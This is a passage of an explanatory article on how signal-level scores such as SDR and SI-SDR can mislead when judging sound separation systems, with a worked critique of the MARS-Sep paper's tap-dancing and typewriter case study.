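# Why signal-level benchmark gains can mislead: proxy scores and the intended goal in sound separation and other machine learning evaluation

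## The separation task and the score that stands in for success

Sound separation is the task of recovering individual sounds from a recording in which they overlap. Karaoke programs use it to remove the singer from a song, hearing aids use it to isolate a voice in a noisy room, and film editors use it to separate footsteps from traffic noise. Older systems handle a short, fixed list of sounds, such as speech, or the vocals, drums and bass of a pop song. Newer ones can extract whatever sound a user describes in ordinary words.

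Researchers mostly grade sound separation systems by measuring how closely the output matches a clean recording of the wanted sound. This score is easy to compute and repeatable, but it can improve while the output still contains the wrong sound.

### Mixtures, queries and masks

Take a short clip in which one person tap-dances while another types on a typewriter, and suppose a user wants only the dancing. A digital recording, or waveform, is a long list of numbers: a microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a computer stores that voltage thousands of times a second. When two sounds reach the microphone together, their pressures add. The clip is therefore a *mixture*, a sum of the separate sounds, which the field calls sources:

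x(t) = s_tap(t) + s_type(t)

A third sound would add a third term. The system receives x and has to find s_tap. At each instant it has one known number and two unknown ones. If the mixture has the value 0.3, the dancing may have contributed 0.1 and the typing 0.2, or the dancing 0.5 and the typing −0.2, and arithmetic alone can't show which. *What is Source Separation?*, a chapter of an online tutorial on music separation, calls such a problem underdetermined. A system can solve it only by using what it has learned from other recordings about how shoes and typewriters usually sound.

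It also needs a *query* that specifies which sound to look for. The query can be a label from a fixed list, an example recording, a picture or a phrase. *Separate What You Describe* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced free-text queries such as "a man tells a joke followed by people laughing". Each kind of query has its drawbacks. *FlowSep 2* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system built on labels usually needs retraining before it can go beyond its list, and that a query by example requires the user to have an example. A text query can also fail when two sounds in the clip fit the same description. Partly for that reason, *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) lets the user combine text with a region of the video or a stretch of time. In the running example, the query is "the sound of tap dancing".

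Many systems first convert the waveform into a *spectrogram*, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. *Representing Audio*, from the same tutorial, explains that the computer takes a very short stretch of sound, works out how much of it lies at each frequency, records the result as one column of the grid, then moves forward a little and repeats. *MARS-Sep* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses 64-millisecond stretches and moves forward 16 milliseconds at a time, so a four-second clip becomes a grid of roughly 130,000 cells. A steady hum appears as a horizontal line, while a click appears as a vertical stripe because its energy spreads over many frequencies at once. Zhang and colleagues chose tap dancing and typing as a hard test because both consist of clicks.

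A *mask* is a second grid of the same size, filled with numbers between 0 and 1. The system multiplies each cell of the spectrogram by the matching number in the mask: 1 keeps the cell, 0 silences it, 0.3 keeps three tenths. *DGMO* (2025), a paper on separation by text query, writes the whole operation in one line:

s* = x ⊙ M(x, q)

Here q is the query, M(x, q) is the mask the system computes from the mixture and the query, and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. The system converts the product back into a waveform, which is the output.

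When a shoe and a key strike at the same instant, one cell holds energy from both, and the mask can only scale the cell as a whole. *TF Representations and Masking*, another chapter of the tutorial, describes "soft" masks that split such a cell proportionally, but a mask value of 0.6 keeps six tenths of both sounds. A value that is too high leaves typing in the output, and one that is too low removes some of the dancing. Yuan and colleagues report both faults in mask-based systems. Like Shi and colleagues, they instead use a system that generates a new recording of the wanted sound, starting from random noise and using the mixture and the query as guides. This avoids scaling shared cells, but *DGMO* defends masks on the ground that a system that generates sound directly may add artefacts that were never in the mixture.

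### What the user wants

The intended goal is what the user wants from the system. Here, the output should contain all of the tap dancing and none of the typing, and the dancing should be undamaged. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate outputs on almost the same three criteria, which they called recall, precision and faithfulness. *Interference* is whatever remains of the unwanted sounds, and an *artefact* is damage that comes from the processing rather than from any of the original sounds.

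"Undamaged" here means that the dancing sounds as it did in the mixture, even if it might have sounded better in a good studio. If the room echoed, the separated dancing should echo too. Shi and colleagues distinguish separation in this sense from enhancement, which aims to restore or improve a recording.

Some of these parts are easy to satisfy if the others don't count. A system can preserve the dancing perfectly by returning the mixture unchanged, or remove all of the typing by returning silence. A single score therefore has to weigh the parts against each other, and the right weights depend on what the user will do with the output. Someone who lays the dancing under a music track can tolerate a slight metallic edge because the music will cover it. *What is Source Separation?* makes this point about remixes. Someone who wants to count the dancer's steps would mind a stray typewriter click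 far more.

### Where the reference comes from

The obvious way to check an output is to listen to it. Shi and colleagues call listening tests the gold standard, but also expensive, slow and hard to scale. In *Separate Anything You Describe*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested their system AudioSep on eight sets of mixtures, 27,108 in all. At five seconds each, one listener would need almost 38 hours to hear every output once. Listening is even less practical during training, which for AudioSep took four million steps with 96 mixtures in each. A computer has to grade those outputs, and it needs something to compare them with.

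The *reference* is the clean recording of the wanted sound. Benchmark makers have it because they create the mixture themselves. For example, they take a clip of tap dancing alone and a clip of typing alone, adjust the loudness of the typing, add the two lists of numbers and give the sum to the system. The dancing clip is the reference. Liu and colleagues did this with ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 short environmental recordings in 50 classes. They mixed clips from different classes at equal energy, making 40 mixtures per class. With AudioCaps, a collection of captioned clips, they also compared the sound tags of the two clips to keep the kind of sound named in the query out of the background.

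Real recordings of everyday sound rarely come with a clean reference for each source. If somebody films a dancer in a busy office, the microphone records only the sum of the sounds. The dancer could repeat the routine in a quiet room, but the new performance would produce a different waveform, so a sample-by-sample comparison would be meaningless. Partial exceptions include studio music, where each instrument is often recorded on its own track, and some collections of conversations that keep each speaker's audio separate.

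Artificial mixtures are therefore necessary, but they have drawbacks. Random pairing produces scenes that nobody would hear, such as Shi and colleagues' example of a stadium crowd over forest birdsong. The reference may also contain unwanted sounds. Clips from online video usually contain several sounds at once, and Liu and colleagues had to pick out 100 clean clips by hand for one of their test sets. Suppose the tap-dancing clip includes a faint audience murmur. A system that removes the murmur has done what the user asked, but its output matches the reference less closely than if it had kept the murmur.

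### Decibels and embeddings

A *signal-level score* is a score that a computer works out from the energy of the difference between the output waveform and the reference waveform. Energy here means the sum of the squared values. Researchers state such scores as ratios of two energies, in *decibels* (dB):

ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(E₁ / E₂)

Ten decibels is a factor of 10 in energy, and 3 decibels is a factor of about 2. Equal energies give 0 dB, and a negative figure means the second energy is larger. Adding decibels multiplies the ratios, so 13 dB is a factor of about 20. A difference of 0.2 dB changes the energy ratio by only about 5 per cent.

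The most common signal-level score is the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which compares the energy of the wanted sound with the energy of all error. AudioSep improved SDR by an average of 10.04 dB on the ESC-50 mixtures. Those mixtures started at 0 dB, with as much unwanted sound as wanted, so the error fell to roughly a tenth of the energy of the wanted sound. The score does not show whether the remaining error is typing, missing taps or metallic distortion.

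Nothing in this calculation involves the idea of typing, or of dancing. To measure what kind of sound came out, researchers use *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, by which a trained model represents a sound, a text or an image, so that things with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two such lists and ignores their lengths:

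cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6.

CLAP, short for contrastive language-audio pretraining, is a family of models that place sounds and captions in a shared embedding space. Training moves each sound closer to its own caption and further from the captions of other sounds. Zhang and colleagues define the *CLAP score* of an output as the cosine similarity between the embedding of the separated audio and the embedding of the text query. It is a *semantic measure*, meaning that it scores whether the output is the kind of sound the user asked for. It requires no reference, so it can also be used on real recordings, but Shi and colleagues found that it agrees poorly with listeners' judgments.

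### The proxy and the goal

SDR and the CLAP score are both *proxies*, measurable quantities that researchers use in place of the intended goal. Nobody can compute whether a system has extracted "all of the dancing, none of the typing, no damage" from a film clip of an office, and without proxies researchers would have little way to tell whether they were making progress. The difficulty is that people also use proxies to train systems, choose between systems and justify publishing results.

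The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later, blunter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, and took the idea from a book chapter by Keith Hoskin.

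Campbell's law is probably a little older. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell formulated versions of it from 1969. The best-known version, from 1976, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the processes it was meant to monitor. His example was the school test. Campbell thought test scores may be valuable indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value and damage the teaching once they become its purpose.

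These are adages, not theorems, and both came from institutions where many people had reasons to game a number. A separation system has no such reasons, but training it and choosing a winner from many candidates can still put pressure on a score. A proxy can also go wrong without any pressure, because it leaves out something the user cares about.

The scores are still useful. On the AudioCaps mixtures, AudioSep improved SDR by 8.22 dB and an earlier system, LASS-Net, by 3.32 dB, a gap of about a factor of 3 in energy. It would be surprising if listeners preferred LASS-Net. But a score can be informative on average and still mislead in a particular comparison. If listeners agreed with the score about which of two outputs was better in 80 clips out of 100, the score would clearly be useful, but it would be wrong about the other 20. Those 20 may well be concentrated where the wanted and unwanted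 sounds resemble each other, which is also where a user most needs the help. Zhang and colleagues report one such clip, in which an earlier system, OmniSep, earned a high SDR for extracting the tap dancing even though the typewriter was still audible.

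## How the signal-level scores work and what they leave out

An output can have a high SDR while the typewriter is still audible, because the score depends only on the energy of the difference between the output and the reference. Researchers calculate that energy in several ways, and two variants of the score can differ by 16 dB on the same recording, even though they have similar names and often appear side by side in a results table.

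### The plain ratio and the scaling factor

Write s for the reference and ŝ for the output. The simplest form of SDR is

SDR = 10 × log₁₀(‖s‖² / ‖ŝ − s‖²)

where ‖s‖² is the energy of s. The computer subtracts the reference from the output sample by sample and counts everything left over as error. Mitsufuji, Fabbro and colleagues (2021), in *Music Demixing Challenge 2021*, used this formula to rank the entries of 61 teams in a music separation contest.

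The plain ratio depends on volume. If an output matches the reference perfectly except that its amplitude is halved, the error has a quarter of the reference's energy, so the SDR is only 6 dB. Changing the volume can also raise the score without improving the separation. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR – Half-Baked or Well Done?*, consider a mixture in which the wanted and unwanted sounds have equal energy and are uncorrelated, meaning that their waveforms don't tend to rise and fall together. A system that returns this mixture unchanged scores 0 dB. If it returns the mixture at half the amplitude, it scores 3 dB, although the output contains the same sounds in the same proportions.

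Their remedy is the scale-invariant SDR, or SI-SDR, which adjusts the volume of the reference before comparing:

α = (ŝ · s) / ‖s‖²

SI-SDR = 10 × log₁₀(‖αs‖² / ‖ŝ − αs‖²)

Here ŝ · s means multiplying the two recordings sample by sample and adding up the products. The scaling factor α brings αs as close as possible to the output. For the flawless but quiet output, α is 0.5, no error remains, and the score is infinite. For the half-volume mixture, α is again 0.5, the unwanted sound remains as error at half volume, and the score is back at 0 dB.

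Scheibler (2021), in *SDR — Medium Rare with Fast Computations*, interprets this formula geometrically. If each recording is an arrow in a space with one dimension per sample, SI-SDR depends only on the angle between the output and the reference. An angle of 45 degrees gives 0 dB, about 18 degrees gives 10 dB, and about 6 degrees gives 20 dB. The CLAP score also comes from an angle, but between embeddings instead of raw samples.

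Papers often report SI-SDRi, the improvement over doing nothing:

SI-SDRi = SI-SDR(ŝ, s) − SI-SDR(x, s)

where x is the untouched mixture. A negative value means that the output fits the reference worse than the mixture did.

Ignoring volume also has a drawback, because SI-SDR doesn't measure whether a separated sound is at its original level. An editor who wants to put the separated sound of dancing back into a film scene needs it at that level. Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a scale-dependent variant for such cases.

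### Splitting the error into interference and artefacts

Neither formula shows what the error consists of. *30+ Years of Source Separation Research* (2025) credits the usual way of dividing it to Vincent and colleagues, whose 2006 work led to a widely used software toolkit called BSS Eval. The toolkit treats the output as a sum of parts:

ŝ = s_target + e_interf + e_artif

To find the parts, it first adjusts the wanted reference, the dancing, to match the output as closely as possible, which gives s_target. It then fits the dancing and typing references together, and whatever the typing adds to the fit is e_interf. The remainder, which no combination of the references can reproduce, is e_artif. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) describes the original version, which has a fourth part for background noise.

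Three ratios follow:

SDR = 10 × log₁₀(‖s_target‖² / ‖e_interf + e_artif‖²)

SIR = 10 × log₁₀(‖s_target‖² / ‖e_interf‖²)

SAR = 10 × log₁₀(‖s_target + e_interf‖² / ‖e_artif‖²)

The signal-to-interference ratio (SIR) counts only the unwanted sounds as error, and the signal-to-artefacts ratio (SAR) counts only the processing damage. SAR's numerator includes the interference, so leaving more typing in the output raises SAR slightly. Le Roux and colleagues object to this and use only the target as the numerator. With their definitions, interference and artefacts, each as a share of the target, add up to the total error as a share of the target.

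Suppose two models extract the tap dancing with an energy of 1000, and their errors are uncorrelated, so the energies of the errors add.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interference (typing) | 9 | 1 |
| Artefacts | 1 | 15 |
| Total error | 10 | 16 |
| SDR | 20.0 dB | 18.0 dB |
| SIR | 20.5 dB | 30.0 dB |
| SAR | 30.0 dB | 18.2 dB |

Model A leaves nine times as much typing noise in the output as Model B, but its SDR is 2 dB higher, so a researcher who reports SDR alone will publish Model A.

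Which model is better depends on what the output is for, but SDR applies a fixed weighting that users did not choose, counting a unit of leftover typing noise the same as a unit of damage to the target sound.

### The 512-tap filter

The version of BSS Eval that most researchers used adjusted more than the volume of the reference before measuring the error. It applied a 512-tap filter, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and the 511 before it, a span of 32 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. It computed the 512 weights that brought the reference closest to the output.

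A system shouldn't lose marks for reproducing echoes that were really in the recording, and the filter was meant to prevent this. A benchmark maker may have a dry studio recording of a sound, while the microphone picked up the same sound with the echoes of a room. A short filter can roughly imitate the room's effect.

But a filter can also remove whole bands of frequencies. If a system strips the treble from the dancing and turns the taps into dull thuds, the toolkit can find a filter that strips the same treble from the reference. The two then match, and the missing treble no longer counts as error.

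To show how far this can go, Le Roux and colleagues took a clean recording of one male speaker and searched by computer for the frequency filter that would make its SI-SDR as low as possible. The resulting filter let through only a couple of narrow bands and removed much of the speech. The filtered recording had an SI-SDR of −4.7 dB, but the toolkit's SDR was 11.6 dB, which would have looked respectable in a results table.

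In another test, they added white noise to the speech, 15 dB below it, and deleted more and more of the frequencies. SI-SDR fell steadily, but the toolkit's SDR stayed between 10 and 15 dB until almost nothing was left, and even rose when about 40 per cent of the frequencies were gone. They also added noise to just one band, as strong as the speech there. The best fixed gain for that band is about half, and SI-SDR peaked near that setting. The toolkit's SDR kept rising as they turned the band down to zero, which removed the speech in it along with the noise.

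These are deliberately extreme cases, and real systems rarely delete most of the spectrum. Le Roux and colleagues collected published results on a standard benchmark of two overlapping speakers, for systems whose outputs sounded good, and found that the toolkit's SDR exceeded SI-SDR by 0.3 to 0.6 dB. That gap is fairly small, but it varied between systems by up to 0.3 dB, and papers in the field had been claiming progress on differences of about 0.1 dB.

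Some evidence also supports the filter. Scheibler trained networks to separate speakers recorded by several microphones in echoing rooms, using SI-SDR as the training target for one network and the 512-tap SDR for another. He then ran a speech recogniser on the outputs. With two speakers, the recogniser got 31.6 per cent of words wrong after SI-SDR training and 30.2 per cent after training with the filter. Doubling the filter to 1,024 taps reduced the errors to 29.4 per cent. This is better evidence than a higher SDR would have been, because he did not train the networks on word errors. However, the recordings used several microphones, while Le Roux and colleagues were complaining about separation from a single one.

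Both scores remain in use. The survey *Advances in Speech Separation* (2025) recommends SI-SDR or SI-SDRi as the primary measure, with the older SDR alongside it so that readers can compare new results with old ones. *Learning Where to Split* (2026) reports both SI-SDR and an SDR with the default 512 taps. SI-SDR penalizes missing frequencies, which the older SDR could fail to do, but it still measures error by energy against a single reference waveform, which causes the remaining problems.

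### Energy is not meaning

Suppose the dancing has an energy of 1000 and one soft tap accounts for 5 of it. The system might drop that tap, let through one faint keystroke, or add a barely noticeable hiss spread over the whole clip. If each of these errors has an energy of 5, any one of them alone gives an SDR of 23 dB. Someone counting steps gets the wrong number in the first case, may get it wrong in the second, and has no trouble with the third.

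The online tutorial on music separation lets readers hear the same song separated by two systems, ConvTasNet and Open-Unmix. The two outputs have equal SDRs, but the tutorial describes the ConvTasNet output as sounding much worse. The example shows that outputs with equal scores can differ in quality, but finding out how often this happens would require larger listening tests than one pair of clips and a few expert listeners.

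SIR and SAR report each kind of error separately, but this helps only if the toolkit sorts the error correctly, and it can misclassify a stray keystroke. Suppose the typist strikes ten keys, each with an energy of 10, and the system removes nine of them completely but lets the tenth through at full volume. A listener would say that the whole error is typing. If each reference gets a single scaling factor, however, the toolkit can only match the error to a scaled copy of the *entire* typing track. The best fit is the whole track at one tenth of its amplitude, which has an energy of only 1. The other 9 units match no scaled copy of any reference, so the toolkit counts them as artefacts.

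The SIR is therefore 30 dB, the same as Model B's, even though the output contains a keystroke at full volume. The SDR is 20 dB. Nearly all of the error from a dropped tap also counts as artefact, because no scaled copy of the dancing has one tap missing. None of the three ratios separately measures wanted sound that the system left out.

Le Roux and colleagues raise the more general concern that a single fit over the whole recording may give little insight into the errors of machine learning systems, which change their processing from moment to moment. They still define scale-invariant versions of SIR and SAR, but say it is debatable whether splitting error into interference and artifacts is still relevant.

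A simpler weakness of SAR is that it can be very high even when nothing has been separated. In *ZeroSep*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025) scored an untouched mixture as though it were a separated output. Its SDR and SIR were both 0.31 dB, as expected when the wanted and unwanted sounds are about equally strong. Its SAR was 149.90 dB, a ratio of about a thousand million million to one, so the "artefacts" were probably just rounding errors.

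The figure is correct, because a system that does no processing adds no artifacts. A very high SAR can therefore mean that a system has hardly changed the mixture, and a reader can't tell without also looking at the SIR.

### What an average conceals

A benchmark result is usually the mean score over many clips, so a system can rank higher despite failing completely on one of them. If one system scores 10 dB on each of ten clips, and another scores 12 dB on nine of them and −5 dB on the tenth, where it extracted the wrong sound, the second system ranks higher, with a mean of 10.3 dB against 10 dB.

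Speech researchers call this kind of failure target confusion. In *target speaker extraction*, the user supplies a short recording of one person's voice and asks the model to extract that person's speech from a conversation. *Target Confusion in End-to-end Speaker Extraction* (2022) describes models that return the other speaker's voice instead, and that speech may be clear.

SI-SDR drops sharply on a clip with such a swap, because the output contains almost nothing of the reference. But an average over a whole dataset may obscure rare cases, as *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) points out. Some papers therefore also report the share of clips with a negative SI-SDRi, which *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (2025) uses as a measure of target confusion. This measure is approximate, since a badly damaged recording of the right speaker can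 also score below zero.

*EvoTSE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the mean SI-SDRi and the percentage of clips below zero, and its results include a real case like the ten-clip example. On 3,000 two-speaker mixtures from the Libri2Mix collection, a baseline system had a mean of 16.65 dB, with 4.6 per cent of clips below zero. One version of the paper's own system, which had also trained on emotional speech, had a mean of 17.43 dB, with 5.1 per cent below zero. The mean rose by almost 0.8 dB while the number of probable wrong-speaker clips rose from about 138 to about 153. That increase is small and could be partly chance, but a reader could not have detected it from the means alone.

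Their results on emotional speech show a different weakness of the mean. The baseline, which had not trained on such speech, averaged 2.09 dB overall. It averaged 13.37 dB on the clips where it scored above zero, and the other 23.9 per cent must have averaged about −34 dB, so the overall mean describes neither group. A version of the new system with the same training data raised the mean to 11.34 dB, almost entirely by picking the right speaker more often. On the clips where it scored above zero, it averaged 13.59 dB, only 0.22 dB more than the baseline, so little of the 9 dB gain came from cleaner sound.

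Averaging over time raises similar problems, and two different methods are both called SDR. One computes a single ratio for the whole song, so loud passages dominate because they have most of the energy. The other scores each second separately and takes the mean, so a second in which the singer is silent can produce an extremely low score from the slightest leakage. Mitsufuji and colleagues compared the two methods on the outputs of one leading system. The correlation between them was only 0.38 on average across the four instrument parts, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

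Zhang and colleagues exclude a clip from their average SI-SDR if its reference or output is practically silent, because a ratio with almost no energy in it is meaningless. They record how many clips they skip. This count matters because a system that returns silence when asked to extract tap dancing has failed completely, but the skipped clip doesn't lower the mean.

### Matching outputs to references by best fit

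Many separation systems take no query. They split a recording of two speakers into two outputs without any information about which speaker the benchmark lists first. An evaluator who compared output 1 with reference 1 might give a perfect separation a terrible score because the outputs were in the opposite order from the references.

The usual solution is to try every pairing of outputs with references and keep the best. BSS Eval, as Scheibler describes it, scores each output against each reference, then chooses the pairing with the highest total SIR. *Metric Analysis for Spatial Semantic Segmentation of Sound Scenes* (2025) calls the equivalent procedure for SDR the "classical" SDR. This is fair for systems without a query, because the order of their outputs carries no information.

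When a user queries for a sound, the output has to match that query. Suppose a user asks for the tap dancing and receives clean typing, then asks for the typing and receives clean tap dancing. Scored against the sounds the user asked for, the outputs might get −15 dB each. An evaluator using best-fit matching would instead compare the typing output with the typing reference and the dancing output with the dancing reference, and report an excellent mean score of +15 dB even though the system failed both requests.

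Zhang and colleagues use this matching for SI-SDR when there are several sources. The matching does no harm when a system returns one output and the evaluator compares it with one reference, because there is nothing to swap. It can mislead when an evaluator applies code written for systems without a query to a set of queried outputs. Pairing each output with the reference for its query removes this risk. One way to do that is to use a class-aware SDR, which counts a source only if the system also gave it the right label.

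### References that contain noise

All of these scores rely on the assumption that the reference contains only the wanted sound. The tap-dancing clip with a faint audience murmur breaks that assumption, and we can work out how the murmur affects the score.

Jepsen, Christensen and Jensen (2025), in *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio*, write the reference as the true target plus noise, s = s_t + n, and ask what happens when a system returns the true target perfectly. If the noise is uncorrelated with the target, the answer is simple:

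SI-SDR = 10 × log₁₀(‖s_t‖² / ‖n‖²)

The score of a perfect output equals the reference's own signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the reference contains dancing with an energy of 1000 and a murmur with an energy of 10. A system that returns only the dancing, as the user asked, scores 20 dB. If it leaves the murmur in at half its amplitude, it scores 26 dB, and if it reproduces the murmur in full, the score is infinite. The score therefore rises as the output keeps more of the murmur, which the user wanted removed.

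This matters in practice because the authors believe that WSJ0-2Mix, the standard benchmark for separating two speakers, has noisy references. They list 20 published systems that were trained and tested on it, with SI-SDRi between 10.0 and 24.2 dB. It's hard to say how close the best systems are to the point where the noise matters, since nobody has a noise-free copy of the references to compare with. The authors rely on informal listening and on NISQA, a model that predicts how people would rate a speech recording. The references' NISQA ratings rose after noise reduction, and clean recordings shouldn't have had much room to improve.

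Jepsen and colleagues then trained the same separation network on the original references and on two cleaned-up versions of the data. As the formula predicts, the networks trained on cleaned references produced less noisy speech, according to NISQA, and had lower SI-SDR on the original benchmark. However, NISQA's estimate of overall quality didn't improve, apparently because the noise reduction had introduced other damage. Jepsen and colleagues also warn that NISQA is too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The derivation is solid, but the evidence about how much noise in the references distorts current rankings is suggestive at best.

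### Good sound with a different waveform

The errors so far mostly give bad outputs scores that are too high, but good outputs can also score too low. Delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond makes no audible difference, but it moves the tone's peaks to where the original crosses zero. The products in ŝ · s then cancel out, so α is 0 and SI-SDR is minus infinity. The old 512-tap filter would have corrected this fault because it can reproduce a short delay.

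Systems that generate a new recording are especially prone to this problem. They may produce the right taps at the right times and loudness but still get the fine shape of the waveform wrong. Because this error varies with frequency and over time, no single fixed filter can correct it.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect without doing any separation. They compressed a mixture into their generative model's internal representation and converted it back into a waveform. Then they scored the original mixture and the rebuilt one against the same single source.

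| | SDR | SIR | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 0.31 dB | 0.31 dB | 149.90 dB |
| Rebuilt mixture | −23.07 dB | −0.79 dB | −19.09 dB |

The SIR fell by only about 1 dB, which is consistent with the balance between the sounds staying much the same, but the SDR fell by more than 23 dB. On this scale, the error in the rebuilt mixture has about 200 times the energy of the part that matches the target. The same conversion lowers the SDR of any system that passes its output through it, however well the system separates the sounds.

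Huang and colleagues call these scores misleadingly poor and evaluate their own system, ZeroSep, with measures based on embeddings. They have an interest in that conclusion, since ZeroSep generates its output and would do badly on SDR. The three ratios can't show how good the rebuilt mixture sounded. If the conversion made the recording audibly worse, some of the 23 dB loss reflects a real drop in quality. A blind listening test comparing the two mixtures would show how much of the loss is audible.

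## A case in detail: tap dancing and a typewriter

The tap-dancing clip comes from Zhang and colleagues' paper on MARS-Sep, a separation system they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They use the clip to illustrate a "metric dilemma", in which a model that learns to reproduce waveforms can score well on SDR and similar measures while leaving in unwanted sound that a listener would notice. They address this by rewarding the model during training for producing the kind of sound the user asked for. They compare this to aligning language models with human intent, although the reward comes from another model's embeddings rather than human ratings.

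The idea is plausible, and the paper contains enough numbers to check it. They support it less well than the prose suggests.

### How OmniSep learns its masks

MARS-Sep builds on OmniSep, the earlier system that left the typewriter audible. OmniSep uses a model called ImageBind to turn a text, image or sound query into an embedding. A second network produces 32 intermediate masks from the mixture's spectrogram, and OmniSep weights and combines them into a final mask. During training, OmniSep blends the three types of query in varying proportions so that users can later supply any one of them or a combination.

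OmniSep learns by imitating ideal masks, which researchers can compute because they know both clean sounds. The training loss is a weighted binary cross-entropy. For a cell that the mask should keep, the loss before weighting is −log(m), where m is the mask value. This loss is 0.11 when m is 0.9, 0.69 when m is 0.5, and 2.30 when m is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all cells.

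OmniSep therefore doesn't train on SDR, but its loss has a similar weakness, because it treats the wrong cells left by a surviving keystroke like any other wrong cells. With the 64-millisecond stretches that Zhang and colleagues use, a single click falls into about four neighbouring columns of the spectrogram, or at most about 2,000 of its 130,000 cells. A keystroke that ruins the clip for a listener may therefore add little to the loss.

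### Rewarding the right kind of sound

MARS-Sep uses reinforcement learning. The model tries out masks, receives a score for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat the masks that scored well.

OmniSep computes one fixed mask for a given mixture and query. MARS-Sep draws each mask value at random from a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. If the network's own value for a cell is m, the distribution has the parameters

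α = 1 + 9m and β = 1 + 9(1 − m)

For m = 0.9, the draws average about 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.11. For m = 0.5, they average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The sampled mask therefore stays fairly close to the network's proposal but differs a little in every cell.

The system applies the sampled mask to the mixture, converts the result into a waveform, and uses ImageBind to compute the waveform's embedding. The reward is a cosine similarity:

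R = cos(φ(ŷ), z)

Here φ(ŷ) is the embedding of the output, and z is a target that combines the embeddings of the text query, the video frames and the reference recording. The system passes each of these three embeddings through a learned matrix, multiplies the results element by element, and applies one more learned matrix. A feature tends to contribute strongly to z only if it is strong in all three. The reward still depends on the reference recording, but the output no longer has to match it sample by sample.

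Training next compares R with a running average of recent rewards. If the average is 0.40 and this mask earned 0.46, the mask did better than usual. Dividing such differences by their spread within a group of samples gives the advantage, Ã, which is positive for a better mask and negative for a worse one. The network then changes so as to increase

min(r × Ã, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × Ã) + λ_H × H − λ_KL × KL

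The ratio r is the probability of the sampled mask under the updated network, divided by its probability under the network one step earlier. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If Ã is 1, making the mask 20 per cent more likely raises the first term from 1 to 1.2, and making it 50 per cent more likely still gives 1.2. H is the entropy of the mask distribution, and rewarding it keeps the sampled masks varied. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the one a step earlier. Because the comparison distribution changes during training, this penalty slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it close to its starting point.

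One weakness of the scheme is that each clip yields a single reward, which the update applies to every cell of the mask. If the reward falls because one keystroke got through, it doesn't show which cells caused the error, and identifying them takes many samples. An epoch of training takes about eight hours, compared with four for OmniSep, though the finished system runs at about the same speed.

### A reward that can hear the typewriter

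The reward is useful only if removing the typing raises it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing each test clip with a clip of a different sound. They measured how close the text embedding of the wanted sound was to the embeddings of the clean clip and the mixture. With the original ImageBind, the clean clip was closer to the text than the mixture was by only 0.0035 on average, with a spread of ±0.0561. A reward based on that encoder would barely rise, on average, when the model removed the unwanted sound.

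They therefore tuned the encoder in three stages, adjusting only the final layers that map each kind of input into the shared space. The first stage brings each sound closer to its own text label and pushes it away from the labels of other sounds. The second brings clips of the same class, such as two recordings of tap dancing, closer together and moves clips of different classes apart. The third brings each sound closer to its matching video frames and pushes it away from frames from other videos or from the wrong moment. Each stage after the first starts from the best version of the encoder from the previous stage and mixes in some earlier training material so that the encoder doesn't lose what it has learned.

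Tuning raised the average difference to 0.0258, about seven times its earlier value, but the spread was still ±0.0630. If that figure is the standard deviation across clips and the differences are normally distributed, then on about a third of the clips the mixture is still closer to the text than the clean sound is. On those clips, the text part of the reward is higher when the unwanted sound is left in. The full reward also includes the reference and the video, so it may do better than this test suggests.

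The evidence that three stages work better than one is mixed. For audio queries, the three-stage version had an SDR of 7.33 dB, against 6.69 dB for a version tuned in a single stage. For text queries, its SDR was also higher (6.91 against 6.73 dB), but the single-stage version had a slightly higher SIR (9.24 against 9.14 dB) and CLAP score (9.07 against 9.03).

### What happened with the tap dancing

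In their case study of the tap-dancing clip, Zhang and colleagues write that MARS-Sep's output was much cleaner than OmniSep's and had a "marginally lower" SDR but a "substantially higher" SIR.

Their table doesn't support this. It lists an SIR of 24.26 dB for OmniSep, 24.11 dB for the older system CLIPSep-NIT, and 24.01 dB for MARS-Sep, which means MARS-Sep left slightly more typing in the output than OmniSep did. Somebody may have entered the figures in the wrong rows, but rearranging them wouldn't give any system a substantially higher SIR, because the highest and lowest are only 0.25 dB apart. The leftover typing has about 0.38 per cent of the energy of the dancing at the highest SIR and 0.40 per cent at the lowest.

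The description of the sound could still be right. As the ten-keystroke example showed, the toolkit can count most of a surviving keystroke as an artefact, which the SIR excludes. But the keystroke would still count as error in the SDR, so removing it should have raised that score. If MARS-Sep removed more typing and still had a slightly lower SDR, it must have lost some of the dancing or added other damage.

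The evidence that the typing was audible in one output but not the other is Zhang and colleagues' own description. Their project page lets visitors play OmniSep and MARS-Sep outputs next to the mixture and the clean target, but it gives no scores for them. A blind test on the tap-dancing clip would have taken little effort. They also chose the mixture because it was difficult, so even if their description is accurate, it shows only that the failure can happen, not how often.

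A simpler remedy was available too. OmniSep accepts *negative queries*, which specify a sound to remove. It computes

Q′ = (1 + α)Q − αQ_N

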